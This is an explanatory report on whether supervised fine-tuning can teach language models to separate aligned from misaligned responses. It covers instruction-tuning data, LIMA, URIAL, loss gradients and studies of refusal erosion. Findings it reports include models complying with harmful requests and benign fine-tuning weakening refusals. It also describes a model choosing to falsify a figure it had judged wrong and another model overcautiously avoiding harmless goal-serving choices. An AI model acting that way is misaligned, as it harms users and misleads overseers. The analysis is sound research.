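# Supervised fine-tuning for alignment and ordinary instruction tuning: can labelled data alone teach a model to separate aligned from misaligned responses?

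## Background: how a language model is fine-tuned and what its labels say

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a language model on prompts paired with target responses, to make the model more likely to give those responses. Developers use it for two overlapping purposes. Instruction tuning teaches a model to do what a user asks, with examples such as an email and a request to summarise it, followed by the summary. Alignment fine-tuning applies the same procedure to examples of acceptable behaviour, such as refusals of dangerous requests or principled advice to someone facing a hard choice.

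In this report, an aligned response is one that the people who set a model's rules would accept, and a misaligned response is one they would reject. The open question is whether a model can learn to separate the two from a fixed set of labelled examples, or whether it needs reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes new responses during training and a scoring system grades them. The answer affects cost as well as safety. RL requires a far larger investment in infrastructure than instruction tuning, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

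### From next-token prediction to a chat assistant

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it and repeats the process until the response is complete. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly with length. If each token has a probability of 80%, a ten-token response has a probability of about 11%, and a fifty-token response about 1 in 70,000.

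Pretraining sets these probabilities. The model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and training corrects it each time. The pretrained model has learned a great deal, but it treats a prompt as a document to continue. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives this as the reason GPT-3, the company's language model at the time, could be untruthful, toxic or unhelpful. In one example, OpenAI asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with more requests like it, about gravity, relativity and the big bang. These were a plausible continuation of a web page, but they didn't explain the moon landing.

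OpenAI's fix had three stages and became the standard outline for several years. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. In the SFT stage, about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, meaning good responses for the model to imitate, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with such responses.

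OpenAI then trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses from OpenAI's models for each of some 33,000 prompts, and the reward model was trained to score the higher-ranked response in each pair above the other. The difference between two scores represents the log-odds that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring response, so a difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance.

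In the last stage, the fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 further prompts with no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and an RL algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO) made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the model's output probabilities close to those it had after SFT, because optimizing too strongly for a learned score leads a model to exploit errors in the score. Labellers clearly preferred the resulting model's answers to GPT-3's. By 2026, several leading developers had rearranged these stages, as Lambert described in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026). They fine-tune one shared model, train specialist copies of it with more SFT and a lot of RL, and merge the specialists into one final model.

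### What a label can record

The labellers of 2022 produced two kinds of record, and a third is common elsewhere. A demonstration consists of a prompt and one response, which is treated as good because it is in the dataset. A tag or grade is a judgement attached to a response, such as a thumbs down, a score out of seven or a category, and the response may be a bad one. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and shows only that the chosen response is better than the rejected one.

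Two invented requests show the difference. In the harmful one, a user asks for a text message that will trick a stranger into sending over a bank password. In the borderline one, a user who mentions teaching a class on fraud to pensioners asks how scam messages get people to hand over their passwords. The grades in the table follow the scheme in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026), which has five verdicts, from best to worst: helpful compliance (4), justified refusal (3), partial compliance (2), unjustified refusal (1) and harmful compliance (0).

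| Kind of label | Harmful request | Borderline request |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Target: a short refusal | Target: an explanation of the usual tricks, such as false urgency and copied login pages |
| Grade | Refusal: justified refusal (3). Scam message: harmful compliance (0) | Explanation: helpful compliance (4). Refusal: unjustified refusal (1) |
| Preference pair | Chosen: the refusal. Rejected: the scam message | Chosen: the explanation. Rejected: a refusal |

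A refusal is the right response to one request and the wrong response to the other, although both concern the same kind of fraud. The label therefore applies to a response together with its prompt, and it depends on how the labeller reads the prompt. Lyu and Rahmani make that reading explicit by having a language model answer fixed questions about the prompt (its topic, whether it asks for a method or for ordered steps, whether it has an educational, historical or fictional setting) and about the response (whether it refuses, whether it contains useful information). Eight written rules then turn the answers into a verdict. Under these rules, the borderline request should get an explanation because its writer mentions a class and asks how scams work. If the writer leaves out the class, no rule applies and the response gets no verdict. If the writer asks for step-by-step instructions instead,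 a refusal is justified whether or not the request mentions a class.

Lambert points out that the chosen response in a preference pair is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternatives. Suppose a model answers the question about scams with a vague reply that neither refuses nor informs. Lyu and Rahmani's rules grade this as partial compliance, which ranks above an unjustified refusal, so the vague reply becomes the chosen response when paired with the refusal, even though no one teaching the model would want it to answer that way. If the same reply is paired with the full explanation, it becomes the rejected response.

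Developers often convert one kind of label into another, and each conversion loses information. Two responses with different grades make a preference pair, but the pair doesn't show how far apart the grades were or whether either response was good. Keeping only the chosen response turns the pair into a demonstration, which loses the rejected response too. Developers collect comparisons partly because it is much easier for people and AI models to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

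Labels also depend on the instructions labellers receive and on how they judge each response. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons. When helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, OpenAI prioritised helpfulness in the training data but harmlessness in the final evaluation. A labeller who applied the training rule strictly could have marked the scam message as the better response. In that case, no training method would have taught the model to refuse by following those labels.

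### Three meanings of "separating"

A model may separate aligned from misaligned responses in what it writes, in the probabilities it assigns to them, or in the judgements it gives when asked, and these are different abilities that need different tests.

To test what a model produces, we can give it prompts and judge its responses, but the prompts need to include harmless cases. Otherwise a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) presents management dilemmas in which one option meets the operational goal but harms people, and the other is safe but falls short of the goal. In a control set, the harm falls only on cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, so the sensible choice is to meet the goal. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model of 2025, avoided harm to people 96% of the time but met the goal in only 13% of the control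 cases, so it was mostly avoiding harm to people and objects alike. Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, had the opposite fault. It met the goal in 98% of the control cases but avoided harm to people only 7% of the time.

Qwen-3-8B also clearly distinguishes more harmful options from less harmful ones but does not choose accordingly. Simhi and colleagues asked models which option was more harmful, on a scale where 1 means that the goal-serving option is much worse and 4 is neutral. Qwen-3-8B averaged 1.07 and human raters averaged 2.14. The model therefore rated the harmful options as worse than people did, yet it chose them more than nine times in ten.

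A model might answer the two questions differently only because they differ in form, and *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested for this. In one scenario Dana, a hospital administrator, must report an average emergency-room wait of 38 minutes, but a bonus that pays for three jobs requires a figure below 30. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), judged that Dana should enter the true figure. When placed in Dana's position, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. Across the scenarios where pressure had some effect, there were 19% of cases in which the model took the action it had judged wrong most of the time.

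Reblitz-Richardson also tested a version of each scenario with the temptation removed, and the rate was still 10%. So roughly half of the gap comes from the form of the question, because the model could reason before judging but had to act immediately by answering with a single letter. The other half is only just distinguishable from zero when measured by majority choices, but the evidence for it is firmer when measured by the model's probabilities. A comparison of two chat models built from the same pretrained Llama-3.1 weights is more useful here. The test found the gap in Meta's version but detected none in Ai2's version, Tulu 3. Later training can therefore evidently create or remove the gap, whatever its cause.

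Its size also varies by topic. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) measured how often open models identified a harm as wrong but still gave guidance on it. The rate was 4% for trafficking and 79% for surveillance.

Probability is the least intuitive of the three meanings. The usual measure is ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that Llama 2 7B Chat, an assistant model that Meta tuned on human preferences and released in 2023, ranked only 40% of pairs correctly on a common validation set, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

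Response length explains part of the shortfall. People tend to choose longer responses, which have lower probabilities. Correcting for length raises the figure to 53%, which is still close to chance. In use, a model samples from the responses to which it assigns high probability, but both responses in a stored pair may be text that it would almost never generate. A model can therefore rank two such texts poorly and still behave well in use.

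Common phrasing also distorts the comparison. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about blocked blood flow to the heart. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct, and a model ought to accept both when asked, but it would be odd for it to write both equally often. To correct for this, the paper takes the log-probability of an answer and subtracts the log-probability of the same answer when the prompt requests an incorrect one. Common phrases score high under both prompts, so the effect largely cancels. Without such a correction, a higher probability is weak evidence that a model "prefers" a response in any sense that matters for alignment.

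### How much a label may contain

Here, "labelled data alone" means a fixed dataset, with nothing scoring the model's new outputs during training. The first two stages of the 2022 recipe meet that condition. The reward model learned entirely from stored comparisons. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, such models predicted the preferences of labellers outside their training data about 70% of the time, not far below the rate at which labellers agreed with each other. Labelled data can therefore teach a network to judge responses, at least about as well as the labels allow, but whether it can teach the same distinction to the model that writes the responses is disputed.

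The line between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) is hard to draw for the model that writes the responses. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, define SFT as imitation of supplied responses and RL as learning from the model's own scored generations. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss that trains the writing model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, fits neither definition. It needs no fresh outputs, and Chen and colleagues class it as "offline supervision", but it also uses the rejected response, which plain imitation does not. Whether labelled data alone is enough therefore depends on what the labels may contain. A dataset may have only good responses, responses with grades attached, or bad responses marked as bad, and a failure with the first kind does not show that the other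 two would fail.

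## What ordinary instruction tuning teaches and what it leaves out

Ordinary instruction tuning datasets contain only good responses, where "good" nearly always means correct or useful. Developers have collected examples in several ways since 2021, each of which taught models something about format, task or length. Very few examples involve requests that a model should refuse.

### Where the examples come from

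The first large collections of instruction data reused existing datasets for single tasks, such as translating sentences or deciding whether a film review is positive. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, rewrote 62 such datasets as instructions. They wrote ten templates per dataset, so that an English sentence and its French translation became a request to translate the sentence, followed by the translation. They fine-tuned a Google model with 137 billion parameters on the mixture and called the result FLAN.

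To test whether FLAN had learned to follow instructions in general, Wei and colleagues grouped the datasets by type of task and kept whole groups out of training. The version they tested on logical entailment, for example, was trained on no entailment data. FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had worked examples in its prompt. When they removed only the instructions from the training data, the model did substantially worse on new tasks, so it had evidently learned to work out the task from the wording of the request. Instruction tuning helped much less on sentence completion, which pretraining already teaches. It made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks.

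In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) trained T0 on a similar collection, with prompts written by 36 people from the research community. Training on more prompt wordings per dataset made T0 less sensitive to how a request was phrased. But many targets in these collections were a single label such as "yes" or "no", which could teach little about writing a full answer.

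The next step was to have a language model write the data. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, started with 175 tasks written by people. They showed GPT-3 eight tasks at a time, had it invent more, and then had it write inputs and answers for them. Filtering left about 52,000 instructions, with answers averaging 19 words. When one of the researchers checked 200 examples, only 58% had an acceptable answer.

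Even so, fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data raised its score for overlap with reference answers from 6.8 to 39.9 on 119 unseen tasks. An early InstructGPT model, trained by OpenAI on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. GPT-3 had written nearly all of the data itself, so the gain is very unlikely to have come from new knowledge. The data taught the model to answer the prompt and then stop, instead of continuing with irrelevant, repetitive text.

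In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) used the same approach with a stronger teacher. They collected 52,000 demonstrations from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and fine-tuned the smallest version of LLaMA, Meta's language model, for under $600 in total. In a blind comparison by five of the researchers, Alpaca won 90 times and its teacher 89. Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's because its teacher's answers were short. The team said that it had not designed adequate safety measures and that Alpaca was not ready for general use.

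These datasets are now mostly of historical interest, although safety researchers still often use Alpaca's data in tests. *Dolci Instruct SFT*, which Ai2 built for its open Olmo 3 models, is a better guide to current practice. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the developers gathered prompts from many sources, including WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and replaced older models' answers with new ones from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The training stage has about 2.1 million examples, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the data. About 302,000 come from WildChat, 228,000 teach the use of software tools, 186,000 are Python problems, and 137,000 give precise instructions, such as answering without a certain word. The mixture also has a safety category, so its developers did not expect the rest of the data to teach safe behaviour.

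### A thousand examples, or three

A model may need far fewer than two million examples to learn how an assistant answers. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and for most of the rest they wrote both the prompts and the answers, keeping the answers in a uniform, helpful tone. They were testing their "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use when talking to users.

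On 300 prompts, human raters judged LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and text-davinci-003's in 65%. LIMA also did better than a LLaMA model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. In tests with a smaller model, better answers and more varied prompts improved results, but up to sixteen times as much data did not. LIMA was initially weak at conversation, but adding 30 dialogues to its training data raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%. Thirty examples seem too few to have built that ability from nothing, so this is perhaps the paper's best evidence for its hypothesis.

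The comparisons with other assistants are weaker evidence. The 43% includes ties, so raters preferred GPT-4 in the other 57% of cases. Judges also reward presentation. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues picked the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from standard datasets. GPT-4 and PaLM-2 judges preferred models trained on these examples to models trained on carefully curated sets. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model trained on LIMA's data with one trained on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On mathematics questions, a GPT-4o judge preferred the LIMA-style model's responses even though many of its answers were wrong. A high win rate can therefore show that a model has learned to sound like a good assistant without showing that its answers are right.

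Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked directly for the change in style. They compared each token in responses from Llama 2 7B Chat with what its pretrained base model would have written at the same point. The chat model's token was the base model's most likely token 78% of the time and among its three most likely 92% of the time. The largest differences came early in a response, in words such as "Thank", "However", "cannot" and "sorry". Words that carried the facts of an answer mostly did not change.

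If tuning changes so little, a prompt might have the same effect. URIAL, the method Lin and colleagues proposed, does not change the model's weights. It puts a description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and three example questions with polished answers before the user's question. On the paper's own test, the pretrained Mistral 7B model averaged 4.63 out of 5 with URIAL, compared with 4.44 for the developer's instruction-tuned version.

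The advantage mostly disappeared on an established test. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) used MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 marks out of ten. Llama 3 70B scored 6.40 with URIAL, while Meta's tuned version scored 8.74. The gap was small for Llama 2 70B (7.11 against 7.20), which the original work had also used. URIAL was especially weak in the second turn, for which its prompt has no example. Part of its success came from the settings that control how each token is chosen. With suitable settings, the pretrained Mistral model scored 6.61 in the first turn without any examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL.

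Developers had trained the official chat models on preferences as well as demonstrations, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning. For a fairer test, Zhao and colleagues used the same examples both as a prompt and as training data. With good examples, the two methods scored almost the same in the first turn, but fine-tuning scored clearly higher in the second. A few demonstrations are therefore enough to make a model answer like an assistant, but not to keep it doing so through a conversation.

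### Style and values

The token counts do not support the conclusion that values are also superficial and that a handful of good examples could supply them. Lin and colleagues class refusals and safety disclaimers as style, along with greetings and transitions. But if a model begins its response to the request for a scam message with "Sorry" instead of "Sure", it has done something different, however few tokens changed. Most of the tokens in a helpful answer could match the pretrained model's choices even if the tuned model responded differently to every harmful request.

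URIAL's safety scores are better evidence of what ordinary examples teach. For each question, Lin and colleagues prompted the pretrained Llama 2 7B with the most similar examples from a set of 800,000 ordinary instruction examples. The model was then almost as helpful as Meta's chat version (3.98 against 4.10 out of 5), but on 200 harmful requests it scored only 2.17 for safety, compared with 5.00 for the chat version. URIAL's own prompt raised the safety score to 4.29, but that prompt includes a written request for harmlessness and, as one of its three examples, a question about torturing a friend with an answer explaining why that would be wrong.

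The description probably accounts for much of the improvement in safety. With the larger Llama 2 70B, a version of URIAL with a single example, about renewable energy, raised the safety score from 1.50 to 4.88. The description shows the model how to handle a harmful request, which an example about renewable energy does not. The result therefore shows that a pretrained model can act on a stated standard, but it gives no reason to think that demonstrations of helpfulness alone convey that standard.

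LIMA's training set included 13 prompts with some malice or toxicity, answered with full or partial refusals. On 30 sensitive test prompts, LIMA responded safely to 80%, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It did worst when the intent was implicit, though ten prompts are too few to measure anything precisely. One user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food that would "look natural", and LIMA recommended a drug and began to explain how to give it. The request reads like an ordinary one for household advice, which LIMA had learned to answer from hundreds of examples.

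### Why instruction-following extends to harmful instructions

Suppose every prompt in a dataset is harmless and every target response does what the prompt asks. A model could fit this data by learning to do whatever the user asks, or equally well by learning to do what the user asks unless it would harm someone. Both rules give the same response to every example, so the data can't distinguish them. They differ only on harmful requests, where the model's behaviour depends on pretraining and on how closely the request resembles those it has learned to answer. A request for a scam message looks a lot like a request for any other short message, so the model may comply.

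Careful data collection can make this worse. Sanh, Webson and colleagues left out prompts with potentially harmful content when assembling T0's prompts. This was a sensible way to avoid teaching a model harmful things, but it also removed the only prompts for which compliance would have been wrong. Instruction tuning on such data makes a model better at carrying out requests but doesn't teach it to refuse any. The pretrained model wasn't safe to begin with, as Llama 2's low scores show, but it was also worse at carrying out requests.

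Some released models behave much as we would expect from this argument. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. Mistral has not published the training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether a lack of refusals was the cause. Developers usually address the problem by adding refusals to the instruction data.

### How harmless data can weaken refusals

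Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its learned tendency to refuse harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, after fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary datasets, including Alpaca and Dolly. They tested the models on 330 requests that the developers' usage policies prohibit. Both models became more likely to help with these requests, although training on openly harmful data had a much larger effect. Qi and colleagues suggested that new training may overwrite what the model learned earlier, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with harmlessness.

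Later work has found the effect in more models and shown that it varies widely. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers seven chat models, each fine-tuned three times per dataset with a method that trains only a small set of added weights. Training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs, and training on Dolly did so in 18 of 21. For each dataset, compliance with harmful requests rose by a median of 22 percentage points. Data for a narrow task mostly had little effect. Results also varied by chance, with runs of the same model on the same data differing by up to 26 points.

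Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for some of this in *Safety Offset Learning*. They argue that the effect of training depends on how the model must change to fit the data, as well as on the data's content. Suppose a model tends to refuse a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Training on that request paired with a harmless answer pushes the model from refusing to complying, as harmful training data also does. The change may stay limited to harmless requests or spread to harmful ones.

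One study found that compliance learned from harmless requests spreads to harmful ones when two conditions hold together. The model must start out with a strong tendency to refuse the training requests, so that fitting the data requires a large change. The requests must also lack any superficial pattern that would let the model fit the data while otherwise refusing as before. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially refused about nine in ten requests in each of two harmless datasets. It complied with 5% of harmful requests after training on the dataset with an obvious pattern, and with 69% after training on the one without. When the pattern was absent but initial refusals were few, compliance with harmful requests was 11%. Each result comes from a single run, but the differences are too large to be explained by variation between runs alone.

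The main experiment used three chat models and a dataset designed to meet both conditions. A safety classifier flagged none of its examples as harmful. The table gives the average harmfulness score of the fine-tuned models' responses to one set of harmful requests, where 1 is a clear refusal and 5 is explicit help.

| Model | Ordinary Alpaca data | Harmless data meeting both conditions | Openly harmful data |
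|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

The ordering was the same on two other sets of harmful requests. A filter that removes only harmful content would therefore leave in data that does real damage, though less than openly harmful data does.

The first column of figures is harder to reconcile with the earlier findings, because ordinary Alpaca data barely affected these models. The results don't flatly contradict each other, because this experiment used 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of the dataset and reports an average grade, whereas the study of seven models reports how often they comply. But the risk from everyday fine-tuning remains uncertain. Chat models also refuse few ordinary requests before fine-tuning, so the mechanism that Wang, Hu and colleagues describe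 probably can't explain all of the loss that Qi and colleagues saw.

A model that refuses less after fine-tuning may still be able to tell which requests are harmful. In the study of seven models, the difference between harmful and harmless requests could still be read from the models' internal activity after fine-tuning, even where refusal had weakened.

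## Why the supervised loss contains no direct comparison of good and bad

A model trained on a dataset of good responses can still learn the wrong rule, and the training procedure does little to correct this. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reduces a number called the loss, which depends only on the probability of the target response and has no term for a worse response to the same prompt. A misaligned response can therefore become more likely while the model learns an aligned one.

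### The loss and its gradient

For each example, the SFT loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target response. That probability is a product over tokens, so the loss is a sum over tokens:

loss = −log p(first token) − log p(second token) − …

Each term in the loss uses the earlier tokens of the target response as context, so the model is never trained to continue from a bad start of its own.

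The model computes these probabilities from scores called logits, one for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the total, so that the results add up to one. The gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss changes as each logit changes, is then very simple:

gradient for the target token = p − 1

gradient for any other token = p

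Training moves each logit opposite to its gradient. The target's logit rises, and it rises more when the model had assigned the target a lower probability. Every other logit falls in proportion to its token's probability.

Suppose the target response to the request for a scam message begins with "Sorry", and the model gives a probability of 10% to "Sure" and 10% to a stray comma. The gradient of the loss pushes both logits down equally, even though "Sure" would probably begin a harmful answer and the comma would only be a typing error.

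*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by treating SFT as a form of reinforcement learning (RL). An SFT update is equivalent to an RL update in which the target response gets a reward and every other response gets zero. A misaligned response therefore receives the same zero reward as gibberish or a second aligned response that the labeller did not write. The implied reward for the target is larger when the model was less likely to produce it. The paper attributes SFT's limited generalization to this weighting and cancels it by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability. This correction changes how strongly the model learns each target token, but it adds no information about which other responses are bad.

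### A worked example

Training on the target doesn't necessarily make every alternative less likely, because training adjusts the model's weights, and each weight affects many logits at once. If training could adjust each logit separately, the gradient would make every alternative less likely.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, each a single token. Answer A is aligned and has a probability of 0.20. Answer B is misaligned but written in the same style, and its probability is also 0.20. Answer C is off-topic and has the remaining 0.60. We train only on A. If the three logits were independent, one gradient step of size 1 would reduce B's probability from 0.20 to 0.17.

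Now suppose that the logits depend on two shared features:

A = u + 0.3a

B = u − 0.3a

C = 0

Here u stands for "sounds like an assistant", which A and B have in common, and a stands for "aligned", which is only weakly visible to the model. At the start a is 0 and u is −1.10, which gives the probabilities above. The gradient for each feature adds up the gradients of the logits it affects:

gradient for u = (0.20 − 1) + 0.20 = −0.60

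gradient for a = 0.3 × (0.20 − 1) − 0.3 × 0.20 = −0.30

One step of size 1 therefore raises u to −0.50 and a to 0.30. The new logits are −0.41 for A, −0.59 for B and 0 for C, and the new probabilities are about 0.30, 0.25 and 0.45. B has become more likely because the increase in u outweighed the direct downward push from the loss.

Further steps on the same example give these results, with probabilities rounded:

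| Steps | A (aligned) | B (misaligned, same style) | C (off-topic) | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 7.3 |

A's lead over B grows at every step, so the model is learning the distinction. But B rises until the third step and doesn't fall below its starting point until the tenth. A developer who stopped after three steps would have a model that gives the misaligned answer more often than before. C falls much faster than B throughout, and B takes about 250 steps to drop below 0.01.

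These results depend heavily on the figure of 0.3. If the aligned feature a had the same weight as u, so that the logits were u + a and u − a, B would fall to 0.08 after a single step. A loss that compared A with B directly would also avoid the problem, because both answers share u and training would change only a.

### Shared words

Good and bad responses often share words as well as style. *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models* (Guo, Hong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. The right and wrong answers are the same sentence up to the last token. Training on the right answer makes the shared part more likely, which helps both answers.

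Suppose, for example, that the model writes the shared part with 10% probability and then chooses either ending half the time, so each full answer has a probability of 5%. If training raises the probability of the shared part to 50% and that of the right ending to 70%, the right answer rises to 35% and the wrong one to 15%. The wrong answer is now three times as likely as before, even though the probability of its last token has fallen from 50% to 30%.

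The lack of a direct comparison matters less for refusals. A refusal and a scam message usually differ from the first word, and once "Sorry" has a probability of 95%, all other openings share the remaining 5%. But two pieces of advice about a dilemma at work may share a tone and most of their sentences, and differ only in their final recommendation. We should therefore expect SFT to teach refusals more easily than good judgement within answers that otherwise look alike.

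### What happens in trained models

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) tested this by fine-tuning OPT-350M, a small language model from Meta. They trained it only on the chosen responses from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people picked the better of two AI responses. The probability of the rejected responses rose along with that of the chosen ones, and some rejected responses ended up more likely than the chosen ones.

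Hong and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a penalty for rejected responses, and they propose a loss that includes one. The missing penalty is only part of the explanation, because the SFT gradient already lowers the probability of every alternative a little. A rejected response can therefore become more likely only if training on the chosen one raises its probability in some other way. This is likely in HH-RLHF because closely related models wrote both responses in each pair, so the two probably have a lot in common.

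Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a more general account of how training on one response affects another. For a small update, they write the change in the second response's log-probability as a product:

change in log-probability ≈ −η × A × K × G

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. G is the gap between the model's prediction and the target, which is the gradient described above. K measures how similar the two responses are to the network, meaning how much a change in weights that favours one also favours the other. A (a matrix here, unrelated to answer A) keeps the probabilities adding up to one. The paper illustrates K with a network that reads handwritten digits. Training it on a 4 also makes it more likely to label a 9 as a 4, because the two look alike.

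In SFT, this has two opposing effects on the probability of a response that is not in the training data. The response's similarity to the target pushes its probability up, while the target's own rising probability pushes it down, along with that of every other response. The upward effect is strongest early in training. As the target becomes more likely, the gap G shrinks, the upward effect weakens, and the downward effect becomes dominant.

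To test this, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned six small models (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) on 5,000 chosen responses from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, another preference dataset. At regular intervals they measured the probability of several other responses to 500 of the training prompts. The probability of the rejected responses rose slightly at first and then fell, as B's did in the worked example. The probability of ChatGPT's rephrasings of the chosen responses did the same. For random strings of words, and for the chosen responses with their words shuffled, the probability only fell.

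The probability of unrelated English sentences also rose at first. The early rise in the probability of rejected responses therefore does not show that the models were learning to prefer bad content, since ordinary prose in general became more likely. Chosen responses to other training prompts kept becoming more likely throughout, because the models were being trained on them too. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with material from the answer to another.

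There is less evidence from larger models. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that extends this work, notes that the experiments on language models cover only models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) repeated the measurements on computer programs and found that SFT steadily raised the probability of the preferred program. It argues that this necessarily lowers the total probability of the alternatives, but one bad program can still become more likely while the rest become less likely.

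Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on the correct answers to 6,615 school science questions. They then measured the probability the model assigned to four kinds of answer to new questions. Correct answers became more likely and text from an unrelated dataset became less likely, but the probability of the most plausible wrong answers barely fell. When the option with the highest probability was counted as the model's answer, its accuracy rose only from 60% to 66%.

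They then trained a second copy of the model on wrong answers, and chose the option that was likely under the first copy and unlikely under the second. Accuracy rose to 81%, with most of the improvement coming from the first few hundred wrong answers. So few examples can't have taught the model much science. As Hamdan and Yuret argue, the knowledge behind many of the right answers must already have been in the model, and training on correct answers alone had not brought it out.

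Subtracting the second model's score probably cancels out some of the advantage of common phrases, much as the correction by Rodriguez and colleagues does, and this may explain part of the improvement. Accuracy reached 70% even when the "wrong answers" were random text from an unrelated dataset. The combined model also can't easily write its own answers, and the test concerns facts, not acceptable behaviour.

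The plausible wrong answers became slightly less likely in this test, whereas the rejected responses became more likely in the study of OPT-350M. So SFT doesn't always make bad responses more likely. The more consistent finding is that it is much less effective at suppressing bad responses that resemble good ones.

### Ranking accuracy before preference training

If SFT raises the probability of good and bad responses together, it should do little for ranking accuracy. Chen and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning several pretrained models on chosen responses only, and found no significant increase in accuracy. They were not surprised, because the models had received no information about how the chosen and rejected responses compared.

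Released models show much the same result. On a sample of 1,000 test pairs from HH-RLHF, the pretrained Llama 2 7B ranked 46.3% of pairs correctly, and Tulu 2 7B, which Ai2 made from it by SFT, ranked 46.7% correctly. After correcting for length, the figures were 52.1% and 51.8%. Both differences are less than half a point, which is too small to be meaningful with a sample of this size.

A pretrained model that scores near 50% on HH-RLHF may still be able to rank responses. On another dataset, of synthetic pairs, the same Llama 2 7B ranked 94% correctly after the correction for length, with no fine-tuning. Pairs in HH-RLHF are often close, and people disagree about which response is better, so the low scores partly reflect difficult pairs and noisy labels.

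A model can also have low ranking accuracy and still write good answers. Llama 2 7B Chat ranked 46.2% of the HH-RLHF pairs correctly, nearly the same share as the pretrained model, although it is a far more useful assistant. Chen and colleagues say they do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality.

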